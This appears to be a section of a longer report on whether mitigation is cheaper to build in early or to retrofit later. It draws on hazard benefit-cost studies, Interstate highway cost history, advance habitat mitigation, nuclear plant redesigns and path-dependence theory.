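*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (Porter, Dash and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known American estimates. The report, published by the National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS), a nonprofit chartered by Congress, calculates benefit-cost ratios for five groups of measures. The cost is what owners and governments spend on construction and maintenance. For a new building, it includes only the extra cost of making the building safer. The benefit is the present value of the losses that the measure prevents, including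 property damage, lost business, temporary housing, deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress.

To estimate the value of flood retrofits, for example, the team placed typical one- and two-story houses on 17 hypothetical floodplains, ranging from ones where rare floods are only slightly deeper than common ones to ones where they are much deeper. For each house, they calculated how much a retrofit, such as raising the house or moving its furnace upstairs, would reduce the expected yearly damage. They discounted this yearly benefit over the life of the retrofit, divided by the cost, and averaged the results, weighting them by how many American houses stand on each kind of floodplain.

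Some of the inputs were guesses. Nobody has good records of how high the floors of older houses are. For most of the retrofits, the team assumed that 30 percent of the houses had floors one foot below the level of a 100-year flood (one with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year), 27 percent two feet below, and the rest three or four feet below. Houses with lower floors flood more often, so a different assumption would change the ratio.

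The overall results appear in the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020). The costs and benefits in the first two rows are for one year of new construction.

| Group of measures | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings that meet the 2018 model codes instead of 1990-era standards | $1.2 billion | $13 billion | $11 |
| New buildings that go beyond the 2015 codes | $3.6 billion | $15.5 billion | $4 |
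| Retrofits of existing homes | $520 billion | $2.2 trillion | $4 |
| Case studies of utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $4 |
| Federal grants over 23 years | $27 billion | $160 billion | $6 |

The case studies in the fourth row include a raised railway line in Iowa, new electrical and telephone switching equipment in Wisconsin, and a higher berm around a water treatment plant in North Carolina. The berm, a separable retrofit, kept out more than three feet of floodwater during Hurricane Matthew in 2016. Some of these projects saved as much as $31 for every $1 spent, but they are individual cases, so the average of $4 may not apply to utilities in general.

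All the ratios use a discount rate of 2.2 percent, which favors measures whose benefits arrive over many decades. If the benefits came evenly over the 75-year building life that Porter and colleagues use, a rate of 7 percent would reduce a ratio of 11 to about 4.3 and a ratio of 4 to about 1.6. They report that the measures remain worthwhile at higher rates, which is consistent with this rough calculation.

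### Why these ratios don't measure the retrofit multiple

In new buildings, meeting the code saves $11 per $1 spent, while going beyond it saves only $4. Both measures are taken early, but they start from different baselines. The first improvements to a weak building prevent the most damage, and each further one prevents less. A retrofit also saves $4 per $1, but because the baseline affects these ratios, the table doesn't show that acting early is 2.75 times as cost-effective.

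Earthquakes make the problem more obvious. The next table gives the benefit per $1 for each hazard.

| Hazard | New buildings, 2018 codes instead of 1990 standards | New buildings, beyond 2015 codes | Retrofits of existing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | $6 | $5 | $6 |
| Hurricane wind | $10 | $5 | $6 |
| Earthquake | $12 | $4 | $13 |
| Wildfire | Not estimated | $4 | $2 |

Earthquake retrofits have a better ratio than stronger new buildings because the two involve different measures. The retrofits include strapping water heaters to the wall, putting latches on kitchen cabinets and bracing apartment buildings that have weak ground floors. The early measure is to make whole new buildings stronger and stiffer. The ratios for these measures would probably differ whenever they were installed, so they don't show that earthquake protection is cheaper to add later.

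Some algebra shows what a fair comparison would need. If a measure costs C at the start and kC later, and prevents losses worth B(early) or B(late), then:

*early ratio ÷ late ratio = k × B(early) ÷ B(late)*

Dividing the benefit-cost ratio of the early measure by that of the retrofit gives the retrofit multiple only if both prevent equal losses. In an invented example, strengthening a typical new house costs $10,000 and prevents $120,000 in losses, a ratio of 12. Strengthening an existing house beside a fault costs $30,000 and prevents $390,000 in losses, a ratio of 13. The retrofit has the higher ratio even though it costs three times as much.

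Retrofits often go to the buildings in most danger, which can raise their benefit-cost ratio. Porter and colleagues' figure for hurricanes, for example, covers $24 billion of work on the houses where it would be most cost-effective. But a retrofit to a 25-year-old building has fewer years left in which to prevent losses, so its ratio is lower than that of the same measure built in at the start, even if it costs no more.

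The cost of retrofitting homes against wildfire is very uncertain. Making 2.5 million existing homes comply with the fire code for areas near wild land would save $430 billion, but it could cost anywhere from $53 billion to $240 billion. The benefit per $1 spent could therefore be anywhere from about $2 to $8. The table uses the cautious figure of $2. At $8, retrofitting would return twice as much per $1 as building to the same code from the start.

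People have applied such ratios too broadly before. A 2005 NIBS study found that one kind of federal grant saved $4 for every $1 spent, and others then cited that figure to justify every type of mitigation. In response, Porter and colleagues published five separate ratios and declined to combine them.

### Stronger infrastructure in poorer countries

The World Bank's *Lifelines* (Hallegatte, Rentschler and Rozenberg, 2019) makes a similar estimate for power, water and transport systems that low- and middle-income countries have yet to build. It starts with an existing estimate of how much those countries need to invest to meet their development goals, then calculates the extra cost of building the parts exposed to floods, storms or earthquakes to a stronger design, for example with deeper foundations or on higher ground.

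The extra cost came to between $11 billion and $65 billion a year, or about 3 percent of total investment. Most of the range reflects uncertainty about how much countries will build. The 3 percent is an average, and the stronger design costs less than the usual one for some assets but doubles the construction cost for others.

The team ran 3,000 scenarios with different assumptions about costs, economic growth, climate and disaster damage. The stronger designs were worth their cost in 96 percent of the scenarios and returned more than twice their cost in 77 percent. In the median scenario, each $1 spent on stronger designs saved $4, and the net benefit over the life of the new infrastructure was $4.2 trillion, the figure in the headline of the World Bank's *$4.2 Trillion Can Be Saved by Investing in More Resilient Infrastructure* (2019). Without climate change, the median saving would be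 $2 per $1.

Hallegatte and colleagues also estimated that if countries kept using their usual designs from 2020 to 2030 and only then switched to stronger ones, the median loss would be $1 trillion. Delay would be costly in 93 percent of the scenarios because countries are building quickly, so each year of delay adds more weak roads and power lines that later disasters will damage.

That $1 trillion is the benefit that countries lose by building a decade's worth of infrastructure to the weaker design, not the cost of retrofits. In the decision rule, it helps a lot in estimating H, the harm while protection is missing, but does not help in estimating k. Strengthening the weak roads cheaply in 2030 would recover part of the loss, and doing so at a higher cost would recover less.

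When infrastructure is weak, people often buy a substitute later instead of retrofitting it. Businesses with unreliable power, for example, buy generators, which are separable from the grid and quick to install. Firms in the countries studied spend about $6 billion a year buying generators and about $59 billion a year running them. As with the radon fan, the purchase price alone makes the late option look far cheaper than it is. A stronger grid would not eliminate this expense, however, because most outages have causes other than natural disasters.

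The 3 percent figure depends on knowing which places are in danger. Without hazard maps, countries would have to strengthen everything, and the extra cost would rise about tenfold, to between $120 billion and $670 billion a year. If the added spending on safe sites prevented no losses, the median return would fall from $4 to about 40 cents per $1, and building protection in early would cost more than it saved.

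## What mitigation designed in from the start has cost

The estimates for conduit, radon pipes and stronger roads are based on a fixed list of mitigation items with known prices, but that list can grow over a long building program. The US Interstate highways are a well-documented example. States built roughly the same kind of road from the 1950s to the 1990s, while what the public expected of a road changed.

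*Infrastructure Costs* (Brooks and Liscow, 2023) found that a new mile of Interstate cost about three times as much in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Their companion chapter, *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?* (2021), reports that spending per mile rose from roughly $8.75 million before 1970 to $25 million in the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. In 1956, the federal government expected to spend $192 billion on the system over about 13 years. It spent more than $504 billion over 40 years, though the finished system had about 2,000 more funded miles than originally planned.

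Brooks and Liscow's *Infrastructure Costs* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the main study, describes the method. They digitized yearly federal records of each state's Interstate spending and divided that spending by the miles the state opened. The records cover land, engineering and construction, but not later maintenance. States usually spend the money before a road opens, so Brooks and Liscow matched each mile with 45 percent of the spending from its opening year, 38 percent from the year before and 17 percent from the year before that.

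The most expensive miles were a small part of the system. States built about 60 percent of it in the 1950s and 1960s, 30 percent in the 1970s and 10 percent later. Averaged over all the miles, spending after 1970 was $6.8 million per mile higher than before, much less than the $16 million difference between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### Why a new mile became more expensive

Brooks and Liscow tested whether the increase arose because states left the hardest miles until last. It hardly changed when they adjusted for fixed differences between states and for three things that make a road expensive to build: steep ground, water or wetlands along the route, and a dense population nearby. Historical accounts also suggest that states often built difficult sections early, because they expected to finish by 1970 and started wherever plans were ready or traffic was worst.

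Higher prices for labor and materials don't explain much either. Construction wages and the national prices of materials such as concrete and steel rose little after adjustment for inflation. Land and preliminary engineering together never made up more than 28 percent of a year's spending, and their share fell over time. So states were probably using more labor and materials per mile.

Household income and house prices fit the increase better. Brooks and Liscow took the relationship between house prices and highway spending before 1970, then calculated how much spending would have risen if only house prices had changed:

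*explained increase = extra spending per dollar of house price before 1970 × rise in house prices after 1970*

For example, suppose that before 1970, spending per mile was $1 million higher for each extra $10,000 in typical house prices, and that prices then rose by $30,000. The rise in house prices would account for $3 million of the increase in spending per mile, about half of the actual increase of $5.9 million after adjusting for geography.

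| Possible explanation | Share of the increase it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Geography and differences between states | −2% |
| Construction wages (three measures together) | 6%, not statistically significant |
| Median family income | 31% |
| Median home value | 51% |
| Income and home value together | 53% |
| Court cases about land use | 38% |
| Court cases, income and home value together | 65% |

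The shares overlap, so they can't be summed. They also show only that two things rose together in line with the earlier pattern. The income figure is particularly uncertain because it relies on a pre-1970 link between income and spending that a separate test did not find statistically significant. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods give different results.

Wiebe (2025), in *Infrastructure costs*, reran the original code on restricted data and got the same results, which held up under several further checks. A calculation error is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but the replication doesn't establish what caused it.

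### Citizen voice

Richer residents may have wanted better roads, or they may have had more influence over what the state built. Brooks and Liscow think this influence became more important around 1970 with the rise of "citizen voice," their term for the new laws, court rulings and social movements that helped residents contest government projects. The National Environmental Policy Act, for example, required environmental reviews of projects with significant federal funding. In 1971, the Supreme Court's *Overton Park* decision made it easier for citizens to challenge government agencies in court.

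The reviews and lawsuits themselves probably added little to the cost, since most of the money went to construction. Brooks and Liscow think the main effect was that states agreed to more expensive routes and structures to satisfy opponents.

Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit is their main example. Michigan finished the first section in 1964 at $13 million per mile (in 2016 dollars), the second in 1979 at $48 million, and the last in 1989 at $86 million. The last section ran through a largely Jewish community where driving on the Sabbath was forbidden, so a wide highway would have disrupted daily life. After years of opposition, the state agreed to put the whole section below ground level, build three 700-foot-long plazas over it, and add noise walls and footpaths. It also had to replace 6.5 acres of wetland with 11 new acres.

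Even here, mitigation may not explain the whole difference. The area around the last section was about three times as densely populated as the area around the western one, which would have made construction harder anyway.

The national evidence for citizen voice is only suggestive, because nobody can measure citizen voice directly. As a proxy, Brooks and Liscow used the number of court cases per person that mention "land use," which includes many disputes unrelated to highways. This measure accounts for 38 percent of the increase in spending in their detailed results, although they give a figure of about a quarter in their introduction. Income, lawsuits, environmental concern and highway spending all rose in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. But the link between income and spending became much stronger after 1970, as one would expect if residents had gained new ways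 to influence projects.

Federal funding may have made states more willing to agree to residents' demands. The federal government covered 90 percent of the cost of Interstates, so a feature that added $1 million to a road cost the state only about $100,000. That share stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the increase by itself. States also had a limited amount to spend each year, so a state that spent more per mile had to build more slowly.

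### What the extra money bought

Brooks and Liscow's *What Explains the Varying Cost of Highway Construction in the U.S.?* (2020) names ramps, noise walls and depressed highways, which run below ground level, as features that made later roads more expensive. Their longer study measured some of these features:

| Feature | Change after 1970 | After adjusting for geography |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles with an elevated structure | Up 28% | Up 10% |
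| Extra distance from indirect routes | Up 17% | Up 6% |
| Share of miles with a ramp | Little overall change, but rising from the late 1970s | Similar pattern |
| Noise walls on all US highways | Almost none before the early 1970s, then steady growth | Not available |

Even if indirect routes, elevated structures and ramps caused most of the increase in spending, the increase doesn't measure what mitigation cost, because these features also serve other purposes. An indirect route can avoid a neighborhood or wetland, but it can also follow the land or create a scenic view. An elevated structure may reduce the harm to the area below or just carry the road over another one, and ramps mostly help drivers.

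Noise walls could explain only a small part of the increase in highway costs per mile between the 1960s and the 1980s. At roughly $2 million per mile of wall, building them on both sides of every new highway would have added $4 million per mile, about a quarter of that increase. Depressed highways can cost far more. Brooks and Liscow cite a newspaper report of costs up to $1.2 billion per mile, but they had no data on how many miles states built this way, so we don't know how much depressed highways contributed to the national increase.

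A depressed road or a different route, unlike a noise wall, is an embedded measure, because a state can't lower or move a finished highway without rebuilding it. Paying for either early may therefore have been sensible despite the expense.

### A higher price but a cheaper trip

Economists also disagree about whether more expensive Interstates are a problem. In *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe (2024) studied a later period, 1984 to 2008, and found that the price of adding a mile of highway lane at least doubled, but public spending per mile driven fell by 10 percent, from 2.9 to 2.6 cents.

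Yearly spending leaves out the opportunity cost of the money tied up in a road, so Mehrotra and colleagues estimated a "user cost" that includes it. Pavement wear and maintenance add relatively little, so the cost is roughly:

*user cost per vehicle mile ≈ interest rate × price of a lane-mile × number of lane-miles ÷ vehicle miles driven*

A new lane-mile cost an estimated $20 million in 1992, or $810,000 a year at a 4 percent interest rate after inflation. By 2008 the price had risen to $49 million, but the interest rate had fallen to 1.2 percent, so the yearly cost was only $587,000. Each lane also carried more traffic. The estimated user cost fell from about 33 cents per vehicle mile to 19 cents, although it would have risen to 53 cents if interest rates had stayed at their 1992 level.

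This doesn't contradict the finding that construction became more expensive. If lane-mile prices had stayed at their 1992 level, the user cost would have fallen to only 9 cents. The two studies also measured the cost of different work, since nearly all construction in the later period added lanes to existing routes.

Mehrotra and colleagues couldn't explain most of the rise in lane-mile prices. More urban construction, union labor and building near water or wetlands did not account for it. The asphalt for a lane-mile cost about $323,000 more in 2008 than in 1984, a tiny part of an increase of many millions of dollars. They suggest that projects may have included more unnecessary or secondary work. They mention stricter noise mitigation as one possibility but did not measure it.

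Falling interest rates also strengthened the case for early mitigation. If the need and design are certain and a 20-year wait would do no harm, using these rates as discount rates lowers the decision rule's threshold from about 2.2 in 1992 to 1.3 in 2008.

### Was the early spending worthwhile?

None of these studies measured whether the added mitigation was worth its price, or whether adding it later would have cost more. Brooks and Liscow suggest that earlier highways may have looked cheap because their builders ignored the harm to people living nearby, in which case paying to reduce that harm could have made society better off. They also suggest that well-connected residents may instead have obtained features that cost other taxpayers more than they were worth.

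There is a little evidence about what higher spending achieved. States that spent more per mile to build their Interstates later had fewer deaths on them, which may mean that they built safer roads. They also spent more on maintenance, so more elaborate roads may cost more to maintain. Both results are correlations between states that differ in many other ways.

The construction record also doesn't show whether mitigation is cheaper to build early or add later, because the same rise in costs is consistent with either. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole $16 million increase per mile paid for mitigation that a state could have added 20 years later instead. With the noise-wall multiple of 1.24, the later work would have cost the equivalent of $7.5 million at a 5 percent discount rate, so waiting would have been cheaper unless the harm in the meantime was worth more than $8.5 million.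 With the Wisconsin culvert's multiple of 5.8, the later work would have cost the equivalent of $35 million, so building early would have been much cheaper.

### Securing habitat before a road needs it

The long dispute over Interstate 696 also delayed the road, whose last section took 25 years to plan and build. California is trying to reduce a different kind of delay by paying for some mitigation before it designs the projects that will need it.

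When a highway will unavoidably damage habitat, regulators can require the transportation agency to restore or protect similar habitat elsewhere. Agencies usually work out what mitigation is required late in planning, then arrange it project by project. In advance mitigation, an agency forecasts what several future projects will require and secures the habitat ahead of time. It can buy land, or buy credits from a mitigation bank, which restores or protects habitat and sells the right to count it against damage elsewhere.

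Replacement habitat miles from the road is separable from construction, so buying it early doesn't save money on digging or detours. Any savings have to come from cheaper land, larger purchases or fewer delays. Regulators may also require less replacement habitat if it is already working when construction starts, because wildlife doesn't go without habitat in the meantime.

*Mitigating environmental impacts in advance* estimates that advance mitigation could shorten highway projects in California by 1.3 to 5.0 months each. The low figure matches an estimate in *The Business Case for Advance Mitigation in California* (2015), which Sciara, Stryjewski and colleagues produced for Caltrans. They applied national figures on environmental delays to 885 planned projects and assumed that advance mitigation would reduce the frequency and length of delays by 10 percent, so the 1.3 months is not a measured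 saving. Both figures cover only delays from the environmental process, and a project that is also waiting for money or land might not finish any sooner.

The financial savings are uncertain too. Sciara and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Caltrans had bought land 1 to 15 years before it was needed, using California property values from 1989 to 2013. Buying when prices were low would have saved $21 million to $39 million, but buying at the peak would have lost $26 million to $47 million. Sciara and colleagues estimate that Caltrans saved $25.1 million by buying early for its own Beach Lake mitigation bank, though an earlier estimate was only $12.3 million.

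Buying land for several projects at once may be a more dependable way to save. Around Elkhorn Slough on California's central coast, a parcel 10 percent larger cost about 8 percent less per acre, so the whole parcel cost only about 1 percent more. But an agency can end up with the wrong habitat if its road plans change, so a low price per acre doesn't guarantee a saving.

Sciara and colleagues recommended a pilot program with careful accounting, because nobody can observe what the same projects would have cost without advance mitigation. California created a statewide program in 2017 and gave it $120 million over four years. According to Caltrans' *2025 Annual Advance Mitigation Report* (2025), by June 2025 the program had funded 17 mitigation projects but spent only about $4.7 million, and its account held $132 million. Caltrans expected to commit almost all of that money the following year.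 Highway projects that use the program's habitat must repay the account, so their payments should eventually show whether buying early was cheaper.

### Redesigning nuclear plants during construction

A builder can also change the design during construction, which can cost more than either designing the measure in from the start or retrofitting it later. American nuclear plants went through many such changes in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators introduced new safety rules while dozens of reactors were under construction.

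Some of the rules followed accidents. In 1975, a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to protect and separate cables so that a single fire could not disable both a safety system and its backup. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it added requirements for control rooms, instruments and emergency planning. Moving a cable is easy while the plant is still a drawing, but once the plant is half-built, it can mean cutting through finished walls, moving the pipes in the way and inspecting everything again.

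New information about a site could have the same effect. Pacific Gas and Electric began building the Diablo Canyon plant in California in 1968, before geologists identified the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore. Regulators then made the company show that the plant could survive a stronger earthquake, and the company had to reinforce structures and equipment already in place. In 1981, the company discovered that engineers had used the wrong reactor's drawings for some of this work. Regulators suspended the first reactor's license while the company checked and corrected the design, and the reactor did not enter commercial service until 1985.

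The plant's two reactors cost more than $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of a few hundred million. Redesign was only one reason for the increase. Inflation and interest rates were high in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the mistake with the drawings added further delay. Some utilities also slowed construction because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. The difference between a plant's first estimate and its final cost is therefore larger than the cost of new safety rules.

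Delay is the main reason a change during construction can cost so much. Suppose a safety system would add $50 million to a reactor's original design, but the rule requiring it arrives after the utility has spent $1 billion. Installing the system now costs $150 million because crews have to remove finished work. If the change also delays the plant by a year, interest at 8 percent on the $1 billion adds $80 million, and keeping staff and equipment on site adds another $40 million. The total is $270 million, 5.4 times the cost of including the system at the start.

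A retrofit after the plant opened might cost less. If crews could do $200 million of work during a planned refueling shutdown, it would cause no extra delay and cost only four times as much as the original design. But the reactor would have to run without the protection until then, and regulators may reasonably refuse to allow that.

Settling the design before construction would have avoided much of this expense, but only for dangers that someone already knew about. When important questions are still open, delaying the start can be cheaper than changing the plans later. In the same example, if the utility had paused after spending only $50 million on land and engineering, a year's interest would have been $4 million instead of $80 million.

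## When early choices make later changes harder

Changing a half-built reactor is expensive because of the work already done on that plant. Other early choices become harder to reverse because of what people build, buy or learn afterward, which can raise the retrofit multiple year after year. Economists call it path dependence when later outcomes or choices depend on earlier ones. Lock-in is an extreme case in which switching away from an earlier choice costs so much that it rarely happens.

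### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

A structure that its owner has already paid for has an advantage over any replacement. Suppose an old pumping station costs $70,000 a year to run, and a better one would cost $90,000 a year, with $50,000 for running it and $40,000 for repaying its construction. The owner will keep the old one until it wears out. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts no longer than the equipment.

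A structure can change its surroundings in ways that outlast it. *Energy Intensive Infrastructure Investments with Retrofits in Continuous Time* (Framstad and Strand, 2013) cites a simulation of Beijing, which found that building more roads would spread housing out. Public transit would then be more expensive to add later, or less useful. The housing would stay spread out even if the roads were rebuilt when they wore out.

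Some choices also become more beneficial as more people make them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they sell more of it, and a telephone is more useful when more people have one.

A shared standard can last even longer, because each part has to match the others. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways now use it, although most engineers have favored something wider. None of the original track or trains remain in use, but the width has outlasted them because track and trains wear out at different times, so a railway always replaces one to fit the other. Neighboring railways also need the same width to exchange trains.

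People who benefit from an early choice may also defend it politically. According to Cowan (1990) in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, US government subsidies for nuclear power covered only reactor types tested in the United States. This restriction helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can turn a small early lead into lock-in. In the model of Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every earlier purchase makes a technology more attractive. With the numbers that Puffert adapts from Arthur, the payoffs are:

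| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier buyers of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier buyers of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier buyers of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier buyers of B |

At first, everyone buys the one they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth by chance. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A. From then on everyone buys A, so its lead keeps growing.

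*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers, here at 21 buyers ahead and 21 behind. The chance that A takes over the market is then:

*chance that A wins = (A's current lead + 21) ÷ 42*

A's chance of winning the market is 50 percent at the start and about 74 percent once A is ten buyers ahead. From an even start, the market takes more than 400 purchases on average to lock in, and until then a little luck or a small subsidy can change the winner. After lock-in, getting someone who prefers B to buy it takes a subsidy of 3 when A is 50 buyers ahead and 10 when A is 120 ahead.

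In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so lock-in does no obvious harm. Arthur also considered a case in which all buyers are alike and B improves faster. A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A, while B is worth only 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier buyer of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. A hundred buyers of A get a total benefit of 1,495, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all bought B.

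These results depend on strong assumptions, which Arthur (1983) sets out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Buyers can't delay their purchase, because their old equipment has just worn out. Their payoff depends on earlier purchases but not later ones, and nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but the United States had only about 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs had no such arms, so they didn't need the layout. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of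 English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors taught it on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most employers had. Retraining typists became more expensive just as changing the keys on a machine became cheaper, so typists' habits locked in the layout, and the main rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY too between 1895 and 1905.

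David considered this the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the newer Dvorak keyboard and worked so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited other studies that found Dvorak's advantage was at most 2 to 6 percent. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) also found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient for their users' needs.

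Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won through typing lessons given by third parties. Historical events may well have determined which keyboard people use, but the evidence that they ended up with a bad one is much weaker.

### When is path dependence a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, later distinguished three degrees of path dependence. Examples from highways show the difference.

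In first-degree path dependence, the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. An agency might leave a measure out of a new road because it correctly calculates that adding it in 40 years will be cheaper, even counting the harm in between. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice but could not have known better. An example might be an engineer's decision in 1975 to put the recommended baffles in a culvert. In third-degree path dependence, people failed to choose a better alternative that was known and feasible, and this is the only kind that is a remediable error.

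Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of arranging a switch as real. If changing every keyboard and retraining every typist would cost more than it gained, then keeping QWERTY is efficient, even if the alternative looks much better when those costs are ignored. By the same reasoning, a high retrofit multiple doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

They also doubt that Arthur's bad outcome would last in a real market. An owner of B who knew the payoffs could subsidize the first buyers, then recover the money from later ones. The next table shows this for a market of 100 buyers. Each new buyer gets just enough subsidy to choose B, until B can compete without it.

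| Buyers of A before the switch | Subsidy needed | Total payoff to 100 buyers, before subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 1,885 |
| 10 | 85 | 1,666 |
| 20 | 111 | 1,487 |
| 50 | 207 | 1,190 |
| No switch | 0 | 1,495 |

At the start, an owner could spend 63 to raise the total payoff by 390, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis. But after only 20 people have bought A, switching makes the group slightly worse off than staying, even though A was a bad early choice.

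The objection therefore depends on somebody recognizing B's potential very early, when B's payoff is 4 and A's is 10. Puffert replies that people usually lack such foresight about new technologies, and that proponents of path dependence had mostly described cases where it was lacking. Many of those cases are therefore second-degree path dependence. In the decision rule, they correspond to a low q, the builder's chance of choosing the right design. Builders can't avoid such errors by being more diligent, but a make-ready provision can make them cheaper to correct.

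### How one type of reactor took over

Cowan applied Arthur's theory to nuclear power. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Other types use heavy water, or gas and graphite.

In the early 1950s, nobody knew which type of reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. One 1954 summary of American studies listed estimates of 0.64 and 0.68 cents per kilowatt-hour for two kinds of light-water reactor, 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between the lowest and highest estimates might be within the margin of uncertainty.

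The US Navy settled the choice of reactor design by developing light water reactors for submarines. By the end of 1960, shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more, which gave light water a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors. In 1963, General Electric offered the Oyster Creek plant at a fixed price and promised electricity 60 percent cheaper than the government had estimated a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. Europeans took these orders as a sign that light water worked and became willing to abandon their own gas-graphite designs, which then reassured the Americans.

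Experience also made light-water reactors cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second by another 4 percent. If the first plant cost 100, the third would cost about 84, while the first plant of a rival type with the same starting cost would still cost 100. But many buyers relied more on promises than on experience. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

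It is harder to establish whether the world chose the wrong reactor, because light water's rivals never had as much money or operating experience. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior and that heavy-water reactors had better operating records up to 1987. When he compared countries instead of individual reactors, light water looked much better, though still not as good as heavy water. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further, arguing that light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and more economical. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also says path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. Light water still dominates, according to NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water*.

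The early choice of light-water reactors looks more like second-degree path dependence than a remediable error, given how little anyone knew in the 1950s. That choice also limits retrofits. A utility can separate the cables in a light-water plant or strengthen it against earthquakes, but it can't turn the plant into a different type of reactor.

### Why long-lived infrastructure may need its own policy

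A power plant or a highway network can commit a country to decades of carbon emissions. In *The economics of targeted mitigation in infrastructure*, Lecocq and Shalizi (2014) therefore argue for programs aimed at places where people are building such infrastructure quickly, in addition to a general price on carbon.

Lecocq and Shalizi point out that about two-thirds of the investment in an infrastructure program typically takes place in the first quarter of its operating life. In a 40-year program, a rule that arrives in year ten can be designed into only the last third of the work, and the rest would need a retrofit. Similarly, states built most of the Interstate system before the new environmental laws. The first projects can also commit the whole program to one technology. Lecocq and Shalizi therefore want governments to evaluate a prototype as part of the program it may lead to, since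 it might look harmless by itself.

*Climate change and the economics of targeted mitigation* (Shalizi and Lecocq, 2009) argues that even a carbon price covering every country and sector wouldn't remove every obstacle to cutting emissions. An investor in a highway may ignore the emissions from the suburbs that grow up around it. Savings from lower emissions arrive over decades, while the builder needs money at the start. Cleaner designs may face other obstacles, such as a shortage of people who know how to build them. These are reasons to look at infrastructure separately, but they don't show that any particular project is worthwhile. Shalizi and Lecocq acknowledge that scarce evidence limits the use of cost-benefit analysis for choosing among projects.

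### Why the more expensive option can come first

A government that wants to reduce emissions can sometimes do better by starting with more expensive reductions than with the cheapest ones. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) gives an example in which spending $25 to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide in industry is better than spending $15 to avoid a ton in buildings.

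Their explanation starts with the cost of hurrying. Skilled workers and production lines are limited, so retrofitting every building in a country in three months would cost far more than doing it over three decades. Suppose a sector must convert 100 factories within ten years, and converting *x* factories in one year costs *x*² million dollars. Converting ten a year costs $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total. If the sector waits five years and then converts 20 a year, it pays $400 million a year, or $2 billion in total. Discounting at 5 percent narrows the gap, but waiting still costs about 76 percent more.

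A factory converted today therefore has two benefits. It avoids emissions, and it leaves one fewer factory to convert in a rush later. In the model, the most that is worth paying per ton is:

*worthwhile cost per ton = carbon price + yearly rise in the value of clean equipment*

The second term can be large early on in a sector that is expensive to convert. In the simulation, the highest cost per ton worth paying was at first twice as high in industry as in buildings. If the limits were $28 in industry and $14 in buildings, for example, the $25 option in industry would be worth taking, but the $15 option in buildings would not.

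The clearest reason to start early in industry is its cost of conversion, which is about five times that of buildings in the simulation's inputs. The result doesn't show that sectors that change slowly should start first, because buildings wear out at 1.7 percent a year, compared with 4 percent for industrial equipment. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues partly attribute the result to industry's larger potential for reductions, but buildings have the larger potential in their own inputs, at 6.0 billion tons a year compared with 4.1 billion.

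A large early investment can also produce small early results. The model recommends investing $300 billion in the first year, which reduces emissions by less than 1 billion tons. A conventional model, in which a government can choose any level of reductions each year, recommends spending $100 billion and cutting 12 billion tons at once. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues consider that unrealistic. They offer the numbers as an illustration, not a climate plan.

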